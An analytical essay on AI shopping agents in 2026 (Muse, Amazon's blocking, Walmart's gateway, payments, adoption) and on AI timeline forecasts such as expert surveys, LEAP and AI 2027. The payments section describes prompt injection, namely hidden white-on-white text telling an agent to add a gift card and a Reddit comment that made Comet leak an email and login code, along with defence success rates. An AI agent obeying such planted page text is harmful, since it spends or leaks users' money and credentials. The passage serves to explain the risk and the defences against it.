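Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains how the agent works. Each user's Muse has its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud, with a browser that can open sites and fill in forms. A separate agent called Sentinel runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet. Muse can use stored passwords and cards without seeing them. When it has found a present, it asks the user to approve the total. Payment goes through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. More than a million businesses accept Link directly, and for the others Link issues a single-use card that covers only the approved purchase.

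Muse soon had rivals. OpenAI launched its always-on agents, Dots, in the same month, and on 21 October Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, which works in the background across a user's connected apps.

Between Operator and Muse, agents became much cheaper and more convenient, and they no longer needed a person watching the browser. But Muse and Claude Duet still ask the user to approve every purchase. Neither is autonomous in normal use by the AP2 payment standard's test, because a person approves the final checkout. OpenAI's Wallet, announced only in November 2026, comes closer to autonomy. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes it as a link to the big card networks that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets.

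### Driving the shop's pages or using a checkout protocol

All four agents in the table can buy things by clicking and typing on a shop's own pages, as a person would. The shop doesn't have to do anything to support this, but the agent can make a mistake on any page, a redesign can confuse it, and the shop can block it. Walmart calls this method slow and error-prone for automated programs, according to EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026).

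The alternative is a checkout protocol, a standard set of messages that the agent's software and the shop's software exchange, so the agent doesn't have to find and click buttons on a web page. OpenAI and Stripe published one, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in September 2025. The agent sends the shop a list of items and an address, and the shop replies with the total, including tax and delivery options. Once the buyer agrees, the agent passes on a payment token that works only for that shop and up to that amount, and the shop accepts or refuses the order.

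Fewer steps mean fewer chances for error. If a protocol cut the thirty-step purchase in the earlier example to five steps (five is a guess), the chance of success would rise from 74 to 95 percent without any improvement in the model.

A protocol makes it easier for an agent to place an order but not to choose the right product. In autumn 2026 the card company Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 trips each. According to Wahba, only 57 percent of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't know what to ask, such as whether the television had to work for games. The 57 percent is an average, so the best agents may do far better.

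The spread of protocols is also weak evidence of how many people use agents. Stripe reports that the Agentic Commerce Protocol runs a new checkout inside Facebook, but there a person sees an advert and taps "Buy now". OpenAI's own Instant Checkout, which used the protocol to sell goods inside ChatGPT, had run into trouble, though an analyst wrote in Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* that it "isn't dead forever".

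### Amazon shuts agents out

Amazon blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, on 20 September 2026, twelve days after Meta released it. Amazon had already asked Meta to remove the Amazon site from Muse entirely, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

Amazon cited openness and privacy as its reasons. Its terms require agents to identify themselves in the requests they send, and it said Muse didn't. Muse could also look through a customer's account pages and past orders if the customer asked it to, which Amazon saw as an undisclosed third party accessing customer accounts. The full conditions, which ConductAtlas excerpts, also require agents to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human and not to get around any measure meant to block them.

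Perplexity, whose Comet agent Amazon had earlier tried to ban, gave a blunter explanation in a statement quoted by RetailWire, saying that "AI agents don't have eyeballs" for the site's advertising. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Brands pay to appear at the top of search results because shoppers might notice them and change their minds. The same article quotes Greg Buzek, a retail analyst, who thinks Amazon worries less about losing an order than about no longer knowing who is shopping and why they chose an item.

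Both explanations are probably true, but disclosure can't be the whole problem. In November 2025, Amazon blocked "ChatGPT-User", a crawler that identifies itself by name and fetches live information for people using ChatGPT (Modern Retail, 2025). Amazon also has its own agents to protect. It put an assistant called Alexa for Shopping into its search bar in May 2026 (Bloomberg, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026), and its Buy for Me feature places orders on other companies' websites.

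The courts have not settled whether a shop may keep agents out. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and accused it of computer fraud. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet from buying on Amazon, and on 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The anti-hacking law punishes unauthorized "access" to a computer. Comet runs on the user's machine. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions, but they never communicate with Amazon's servers, so the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon.

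Muse's browser instead runs on a computer in Meta's cloud, which connects to the shop directly, so the ruling gives Meta much less protection than it gives Perplexity. A 2016 ruling by the same court may fit Muse better. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that the court held Facebook could revoke a company's access even though users had willingly shared their passwords. Neither ruling requires shops to serve agents, and Amazon can still block them by technical means. Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, remains closed to other companies' agents more than a year after it sued Perplexity.

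### Walmart lets them in, on its own terms

Walmart made the opposite choice. On 21 October 2026 it announced the Agent Gateway, through which approved agents can search, fill a basket, order and track deliveries, and Agent Profiles, which let a customer register each assistant separately within a Walmart account. The customer can require approval for every order or let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, and can delete the profile at any time. Walmart compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card. The spending limit allows real autonomy by AP2's test, provided the agent's maker also lets it buy without asking.

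Muse users could shop at Walmart through the gateway from 24 November, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). That was eleven weeks after Muse came out, which is fast for a company with more than 10,000 stores, though Walmart had been preparing for at least a year. It announced a shopping partnership with OpenAI in October 2025 (Walmart, 2025) and one with Google in January 2026.

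The gateway also lets Walmart decide which products Muse may choose from, and neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them, according to Manic (2026) in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It*. Walmart's arrangement with Google is similar. An executive quoted in Constellation Research's *Walmart's agentic commerce vision* described Walmart's own agent appearing "like a window inside of Gemini", Google's assistant. A shopper who thinks an independent agent has compared every scarf may be getting the store's own recommendation.

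So both retailers want to control what the customer sees, and they differ mainly in what they stand to gain or lose. Amazon's customers come to its site anyway, so an outside agent brings it few new orders and takes away advertising and information. Walmart has more to gain, because an agent can bring it shoppers who would otherwise have started at Amazon. There is some evidence that these shoppers are valuable. Wahba reports that users of Walmart's assistant, Sparky, spend 35 percent more per order than Walmart's average customer, though heavy spenders may be more likely to try the assistant.

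Neil Saunders, another analyst 虎嗅网 quotes, expects Amazon to reconsider shutting out outside agents if they start to steer a large number of purchases. The problem is circular, because agents are less useful without access to the biggest shop, and Amazon has little reason to let them in while few people use them.

### Payment, blame and hidden instructions

Giving agents a way to pay turned out to be easier than getting them access. PYMNTS's *Walmart Prepares for a Future Where AI Shops for Consumers* describes how Visa, Mastercard and PayPal announced plans for agent payments within weeks of each other in spring 2025. About a year and a half later, ordinary customers could connect wallets to Muse or ChatGPT. The payment companies had a strong reason to hurry, since they earn a fee whether a person or an agent makes the purchase.

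Liability is a harder problem. Banks usually refund the owner of a stolen card when a thief uses it. But if an agent with permission to buy orders the wrong size, 虎嗅网 warns, the bank may treat the transaction as one the customer authorised, and spending limits only cap the loss. Link offers Muse users free returns and cover for lost or damaged goods on eligible purchases, which works as a private substitute for a legal rule. Free returns also cut the cost of a wrong present, so an agent can succeed less often and still be worth using, although the right present will still arrive late.

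Ordinary reliability tests miss failures caused by fraud. A model receives the user's request and the text of a web page in the same stream of words, so it can mistake text on the page for a request from the user. A dishonest seller could hide an instruction to add a $200 gift card to the basket by writing it in white letters on a white background. Security researchers call this prompt injection. In August 2025 the browser company Brave showed that instructions hidden in a Reddit comment could make Comet hand over a user's email address and a one-time login code.

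Defences have improved quickly. When Anthropic tested its browser agent that month, such attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. By November the company reported a rate of about 1 percent for a newer model on a different test, and said this was still a meaningful risk. A 1 percent error rate is more worrying when someone is causing the errors on purpose, because the attacker can rewrite the text until it works. At that rate, a million agents that read the same malicious page would make 10,000 bad purchases.

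Companies therefore also limit what a deceived agent can do. Muse can't reveal a card number it has never seen, and a single-use card for $38 can't buy a $200 gift card. Asking the user for approval also helps, if the user reads the total. None of this protects a buyer from a fake shop that takes $38 and sends nothing. Ami Badani, the marketing chief of the chip designer Arm, cited a report of 4,000 new shopping sites in the first eight days of November 2026, a fifth of them scams. These figures are third-hand, from *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

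### What people say they would hand over

In January 2026 the consulting firm Accenture surveyed 25,590 consumers in 16 countries. According to Lichtenberg, 74 percent said they would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend to buy something for them. Only 9 percent were open to fully autonomous shopping.

These answers are consistent. The 74 percent compared an agent with a friend, and most people don't let their friends shop for them unsupervised. Someone can rank the agent above the friend and still trust their own judgement more than either. The 9 percent figure is a much better guide to what people would delegate.

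In other surveys, too, far fewer people would let AI make the final decision than would take its help. Wahba reports that 54 percent of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23 percent trust it to handle transactions. 虎嗅网 relays a Gartner survey in which 31 percent would let AI narrow down the options for everyday goods, and 11 percent would let it decide on low-risk purchases. Among people who had used AI shopping tools, 54 percent still had to check all the information. The samples and wording differ, so small gaps between these figures mean little.

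This caution may be good judgement more than fear of something new. In the earlier example, where a wrong present cost $40, delegating was worthwhile at a success rate above 36 percent if the user checked the basket and above 80 percent if not. Visa's 57 percent falls between the two. A wrong television costs more than a wrong scarf, so the thresholds for Visa's purchases would be higher, but it would still generally make sense to use the agent and check its choices. If people are cautious for this reason, their trust should grow as agents get better, without a campaign to persuade them.

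Suleyman's example, buying presents, is easy to picture but is one of the last kinds of shopping that people are likely to hand over completely, because they do it too rarely to form a habit. A household that orders groceries every week can see about fifty results in a year and raise the spending limit as the agent proves reliable. Someone who buys presents once a year gets only one batch of results, and friends are too polite to say which presents they disliked. Ndidi Oteh, who runs Accenture's marketing arm, expects people to use agents first for travel, because booking sites have already taught them to accept recommendations, and then for goods they give little thought to, such as paper towels. Walmart (2026) told investors that agents could put weekly purchases "on autopilot".

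### Who uses agents now

The best usage data cover particular companies' customers, not the whole population. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, software engineering made up nearly half of agents' activity on the company's public interface for developers, far more than any other field. Totals for "AI agents" therefore largely reflect use by programmers, which tells us little about how many people use agents for everyday tasks such as buying groceries.

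Outside coding, the use of agents at work was still limited in mid-2025, when the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed companies. Twenty-three percent said they were scaling up agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10 percent were doing so in any single function, such as marketing or finance. The models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are probably too low for late 2026. However, a company can be counted as scaling up agents even if most of its staff have never used one.

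*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), a study of Perplexity's AI browser Comet, is more informative about private life. It found that 55 percent of requests to the agent were personal, 30 percent were for work and 16 percent were for education. The two largest specific topics were shopping for goods and help with courses. But people who installed a new AI browser in 2025 were unusually keen on AI, and several of the researchers worked at Perplexity.

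Muse's 10 million downloads equal less than 3 percent of the population of the United States and Canada, and many people who download an app open it only once. Visits to American retailers that came through AI rose 393 percent in a year, Wahba reports, but in November 2026 the consulting firm Bain found that AI assistants still accounted for less than 1 percent of retailers' web traffic. Agents also accounted for less than 1 percent of orders over the Black Friday weekend.

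### Does capability or human change set the pace?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that this gap is to be expected. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their essay, distinguishes between inventing a method, building products on it, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned buildings, jobs and training around many small motors.

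In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan update the argument to account for much stronger models. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change, more than capability, will determine how quickly its effects appear. Their view doesn't depend on doubting how good agents will become.

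Much of the shopping story fits this pattern. Walmart's gateway is the equivalent of the redesigned factory, a shop rebuilt for AI agents that don't look at pages. Oteh said at a Fortune conference in December 2026 that the biggest obstacle is how companies are organised, and that most still use "2023 and 2024 processes". Accenture sells advice on reorganising companies, so she has a commercial interest in saying this, but Amazon's lawsuit supports the same point.

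The best reply is that AI products have already spread far faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had 100 million weekly users a year later and 800 million by October 2025. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year within six months of its general release in May 2025. Unlike motors, software needs no new wiring, and a better model reaches every user overnight. A capable agent can use existing shops the way a human does, so nobody has to redesign them first. Institutions can also move quickly under pressure, as Walmart did once millions of people had downloaded Muse.

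Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated part of this reply. They pointed to an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Counting users exaggerates change when most of them rarely use the product. This argument is weaker for coding agents, which some programmers now use all day.

Those examples differ from shopping, however. A chatbot needs nobody's permission to answer a question, and the user can ignore a bad answer. Programmers control the files their agents work on, and can test and undo the changes. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude Code depended on access that a company like Amazon could block. Their rapid adoption is strong evidence that AI spreads fast when one person can decide to use it and mistakes are easy to ignore or undo. It is weaker evidence about purchases, which also depend on decisions by a shop,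 a bank and sometimes a court.

Cases in which capability changed and access didn't, or the reverse, would help tell the two views apart. If a new model made Muse much better at choosing presents, and orders jumped within weeks at shops that had changed nothing, capability had been holding people back. If orders stayed flat until shops opened gateways or banks promised refunds, Kapoor and colleagues would be right about shopping. Walmart's opening to Muse looks like a messy test of this kind, because it came three days before Black Friday and because a gateway improves the agent's accuracy as well as its access.

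Spending limits would provide cleaner evidence. Walmart will be able to count how many customers stop approving each order after their agent has made, say, twenty correct purchases in a row, because Agent Profiles keep each agent's purchases separate from the customer's own. If most stop within a few months, trust follows reliability closely and better agents will spread quickly. If most keep checking for years, habit is a separate obstacle that better models won't remove.

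## Surveys, forecasting panels and scenario models

Suleyman gave Husain his dates without showing how he reached them. Some other forecasters publish their methods. They may average the guesses of thousands of researchers, ask the same panel new questions every month, or build a model that predicts a date from a trend. Enough of these forecasts have come due to compare them with what happened.

### Surveys of AI researchers

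Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the group's *FAQ*. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected estimates from 2,778 researchers of when machines would reach various milestones. Some received three probabilities, such as 50 percent, and for each named the year by which a milestone was that likely to have been reached. Others received three dates and gave a probability for each.

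Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains how such answers become a single date. The analyst fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, then combines the curves. The usual way is to average them:

F(y) = (F₁(y) + F₂(y) + … + Fₙ(y)) / n

Here F₁(y) is the first person's probability that the milestone arrives by year y, and the headline date is the year when the average F reaches one half. Both steps involve judgement, and when people disagree, the result can be very sensitive to individual answers. Suppose half the researchers are sure a milestone will arrive in 2035 and the other half are sure it will arrive in 2100. If one person changes sides, the headline date moves by 65 years. Real answers are much more spread out, but researchers do disagree a lot.

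The wording of the question affects forecasts even more. Some questions in the 2023 survey were about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others were about "full automation of labor", when machines can do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast was 2047 for the tasks and 2116 for the occupations, even though machines that can do every task can presumably do every job.

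The 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and for occupations probably has more to do with how people picture "tasks" and "occupations" than with any view about how slowly companies change, because AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, instead attributes the gap to the time needed for economic deployment. Wording also affects answers about risk, though less strongly. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the survey phrased the question.

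In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts this unstable are not much use for judging an eighteen-month deadline.

The worst forecasting error so far seems to be in the December 2024 survey. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds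 up, it came 21 months after the survey, when the researchers had expected it to take about 29 years.

A median leaves half the probability for earlier dates, so early arrival doesn't by itself prove a forecast wrong. But someone whose median is 29 years away will normally put very little probability on the first two years. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and is more bullish about AI than most, gave such a result a 7 percent chance by December 2027. If the Navier–Stokes result is confirmed, his forecast will have a Brier score of 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible.

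### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel, known as LEAP, to ask about things that will be settled sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, whose answers the institute compares with the general public's. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Panellists typically estimate a value on a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2026, and give a range around it. The institute pools the estimates.

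Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and has compared its forecasts, including his own, with the results.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems with known answers | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, higher than most panellists | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | Todd: 23% by end of 2026, well above the average of every group | 53% by end of 2025 |
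| METR's 80% time horizon | most: 3 hours by end of 2026 | passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | most: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Every forecast in the table was too low, some by much more than others. Revenue passed the superforecasters' figure about five months early, which is a modest error in an industry growing so fast. The mathematics forecast was much further off. Todd expected 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and AI came within three points of that more than three years early.

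Forecasts go wrong partly because of how people extrapolate benchmark scores. Todd had not appreciated that, while scores are low, going from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as going from 10 to 20. Someone who sees a gain of two points and predicts two more for next year will guess far too low.

AI experts underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters and the public underestimated it even more. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions about wars and elections, where it is usually right to assume that next year will look much like this one. Making the same assumption about AI probably made their forecasts less accurate.

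Question wording causes problems for panels too. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and finds new cures for cancer, and 28 percent to slow progress. A commenter objected that this misreports the answers, since the question asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the best match for what happened. If so, an expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid would have answered 25 percent, and that answer would have been reported as a 25 percent chance of rapid progress.

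### What a keener crowd expected

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a less formal survey at the start of 2025. It drew 421 forecasters, mostly through social media and a newsletter. They were fairly junior and expected very rapid progress, with half predicting that machines would outdo humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI scored their forecasts for the end of 2025. Some forecasters also gave 80 percent intervals. The last column of the table shows the percentage of these intervals that contained the actual result, which should be about 80 if the forecasters were well calibrated.

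| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixes to real software | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
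| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The intervals contained the actual result 77 percent of the time on average, which is good. These volunteers also forecast the 2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly. Todd made his forecast months later and with more evidence, but predicted a lower score for a date a full year further on. The result could therefore be forecast, at least by people who were ready to believe in fast progress.

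Within this group, forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly worse at predicting benchmark scores than those who expected such machines later, but the difference was too small to mean anything. The result therefore gives no reason to trust the most bullish forecasters over the others. Someone can expect benchmark scores to soar and still think they are a poor guide to when AI will do whole jobs.

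OSWorld is the closest of these tests to what a shopping agent does, because it requires the agent to operate ordinary software, for example to add page numbers to a document. The best score rose from 24.5 to 72.6 percent in a year, well above the forecast. That rise fits Suleyman's optimism in December 2025, but the score is still far below 99 percent.

Respondents' revenue forecasts were the furthest off, and were too low. The survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. Even with the correct figure, a forecaster who expected revenue to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion, whereas it grew almost fivefold. But respondents overestimated public concern, expecting three times as many worried Americans as there were.

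### Forecasters who grade themselves

In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best AI would have a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks by the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later Cotra called that forecast much too conservative. By then Claude Opus 4.6 had come out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and Cotra's new guess for December was over 100 hours.

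The retraction may have been hasty. METR's November figure for the best public models is up to 27 hours, which is close to the January forecast and far from the March one. METR had moved to harder tasks by then, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and the same models might well pass 100 hours on the old set. Still, Cotra replaced a forecast based on several years of data with one that relied heavily on a single model, whose measurement had a huge margin of error.

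Cotra also made forecasts about ten particular feats, giving five an 80 percent chance of happening in 2026 and the other five a 20 percent chance. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), published interim scores in August. AI had already solved the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad and finished a Pokémon game at roughly the pace of a ten-year-old. Progress in mathematics was far ahead of the predictions. Overall, Cotra thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected.

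The exception matters most for people who want agents to handle everyday tasks. One of the 80 percent forecasts was that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests, including sending invitations, tracking replies, and ordering enough food and a themed cake within a budget. Cotra felt that all the components were there but could find no clear case of an AI doing it. Having AI organise a wedding for 100 guests, one of the 20 percent forecasts, was "very clearly far" from happening. Cotra blamed poor reliability and judgement.

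The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has a longer forecasting record. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. This is a hit rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent if each partial hit counts as half. The report's own team grades the predictions but publishes a reason for each grade, which readers can dispute.

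A score near one half is far better than random guessing would achieve, because most of the predictions are of unlikely events, such as a particular deal collapsing. But it is too low to justify high confidence in every prediction. If the team had called them all "highly likely" and meant 0.9, as Suleyman's words suggest, its average Brier score would have been 0.43, counting partials as misses, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying "fifty-fifty" every time.

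Many of the predictions that missed were right about the direction but too early. In 2023 the team predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. Nobody did in time, but it happened later. Counting partly correct predictions as half, the team scored 75 percent in its best category, products and company behaviour, and 38 percent in each of its two worst, investment and geopolitics, where the outcome depends on dealmakers and governments. The best category had only ten predictions and the worst two had four each, so the gap is suggestive at most.

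### How AI 2027 turned a trend into a date

Scenario models start from a mechanism instead of a poll. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding at a leading company and then speeds up its own development. The story depends on when a "superhuman coder" arrives. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. This definition could be tested because it names both the task and the humans used for comparison, which few uses of "superhuman" do.

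The simpler of the forecast's two methods extends METR's trend. If the current time horizon is H, a superhuman coder needs a horizon of H*, and each doubling takes d months, then the wait is

T = d × log₂(H*/H)

A horizon of 27 hours now would have to double nine times to reach an invented requirement of 13,800 hours, or nearly seven working years. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 32 months.

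But the forecasters thought that doublings might get faster, since the step from a one-year task to a two-year task could need fewer new skills than the step from an hour to two. If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, the wait for n doublings becomes

T = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

With r at 0.9, the nine doublings take 22 months instead of 32. The bigger problem is that the total can never exceed d / (1 − r), which is 36 months here, however large n is. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within three years, whatever level a superhuman coder needs, so the choice of r largely determines the forecast.

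The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", forecasts when AI will max out RE-Bench and then adds the time needed to get from there to doing an engineer's real job. The forecasters gave a range for each input. A computer draws thousands of combinations from those ranges, and the median result is the forecast date. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* reports different dates depending on who chose the ranges. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, got a median of 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2025 to beyond 2050. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the forecast with him, got a median of 2027, and forecasters at the company FutureSearch got 2032.

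The scenario's title led many readers to think its authors were confident about 2027. That was their modal, or most likely, year, and their medians were later. For example, if a milestone has a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 10 percent in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later decades, then 2027 is the most likely year but the median is in 2029. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, another of the authors, answered "Sort of no" to the question of whether they really expected things to move so fast.

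### The successor model

In December 2025 the group released a new model with three stages. AI first automates coding, then automates the judgement that guides research, and then improves itself faster and faster. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a way to date this, because nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder would have. They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. If uplift is U today, and the excess over 1 doubles every d months until it reaches the level U* of an Automated Coder, then

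T = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo put U at 2, d at 5 months and U* at 20. Those values give 4.25 doublings, which would take 21 months and end in May 2028.

The weak input is U, the uplift from AI. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR's experiment measured an uplift between 1.04, which gives spring 2030, and 1.2, which gives spring 2029. METR believes its figures were too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part and risk working without it. Anthropic's figure may be too high, because employees of an AI company have reason to think well of its product. The true value is presumably somewhere in between, which leaves a range of two and a half years for the date.

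The authors also based forecasts on METR's time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, and were encouraged when all three methods gave similar dates. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views.

### How the dates moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and later updates show how the authors' median forecasts for AGI have changed. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

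| Time of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
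| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Over nine months in 2025, the forecast dates moved two to four years later. Lifland attributed his July change to model corrections and evidence that AI was slowing some programmers down. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder earlier by more than a year.

The most abrupt change came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August, Lifland had not expected even the easier coding milestone until 2030. The main reason for the change was METR's study of Anthropic, which the group took to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 percent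 even in the most aggressive version of the group's model.

They deserve credit for publishing that number, but it means either that their ranges were too narrow or that they have now overreacted to one heavily redacted report. Since August they have also assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing them down, so part of the move to earlier dates may come from this new assumption.

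### Grading the scenario's pace

The group checks its scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace the scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that events were moving at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to 75 percent, and by August they put it between 70 and 90 percent, depending on which measures they included.

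This average combines very different results. In the scenario, the SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual model reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's 2025 revenue slightly exceeded the forecast. The scenario's leading company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion. Progress on METR's time horizons was 1.04 times the pace of the curve intended for publication, but 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

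A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that coding uplift was at only 17 percent of its predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65 percent. The reply was that revenue had since overtaken the scenario, and that it is hard to earn revenue from a product that doesn't help anyone. Both points seem fair. Uplift is closer to what the scenario is about, but the authors had also lowered their estimate of its starting level, so part of the shortfall comes from that revision.

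The scenario predicted consumer agents well. It said that in mid-2025 assistants would order a burrito on request, check with the user before buying, and "struggle to get widespread usage". Its authors graded that prediction as correct, and the products available that year seem to support the grade. Its biggest error was predicting that public attention to AI would rise much faster than it has in polls.

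### Did almost everyone underestimate AI?

Todd concludes that, over the 18 months to October 2026, almost everyone expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, except company leaders, who were mostly a little too optimistic. The evidence on capability and revenue largely supports this. The AI Digest's volunteers, for example, had no obvious reason to be cautious but still underestimated revenue by half.

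There are exceptions. The same volunteers were about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but both they and *AI 2027* were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. When the *State of AI Report* was wrong, it had mostly predicted things too early.

The underestimates are also less independent than they appear in a long list. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so his own forecasts often split the difference between the old trend and the new one. The new trend held. Anyone who made the same reasonable bet would have underestimated progress in mathematics, coding and time horizons, all for the same reason. If progress slowed in 2027, forecasters who had learned to adjust their estimates upward would all overestimate it.

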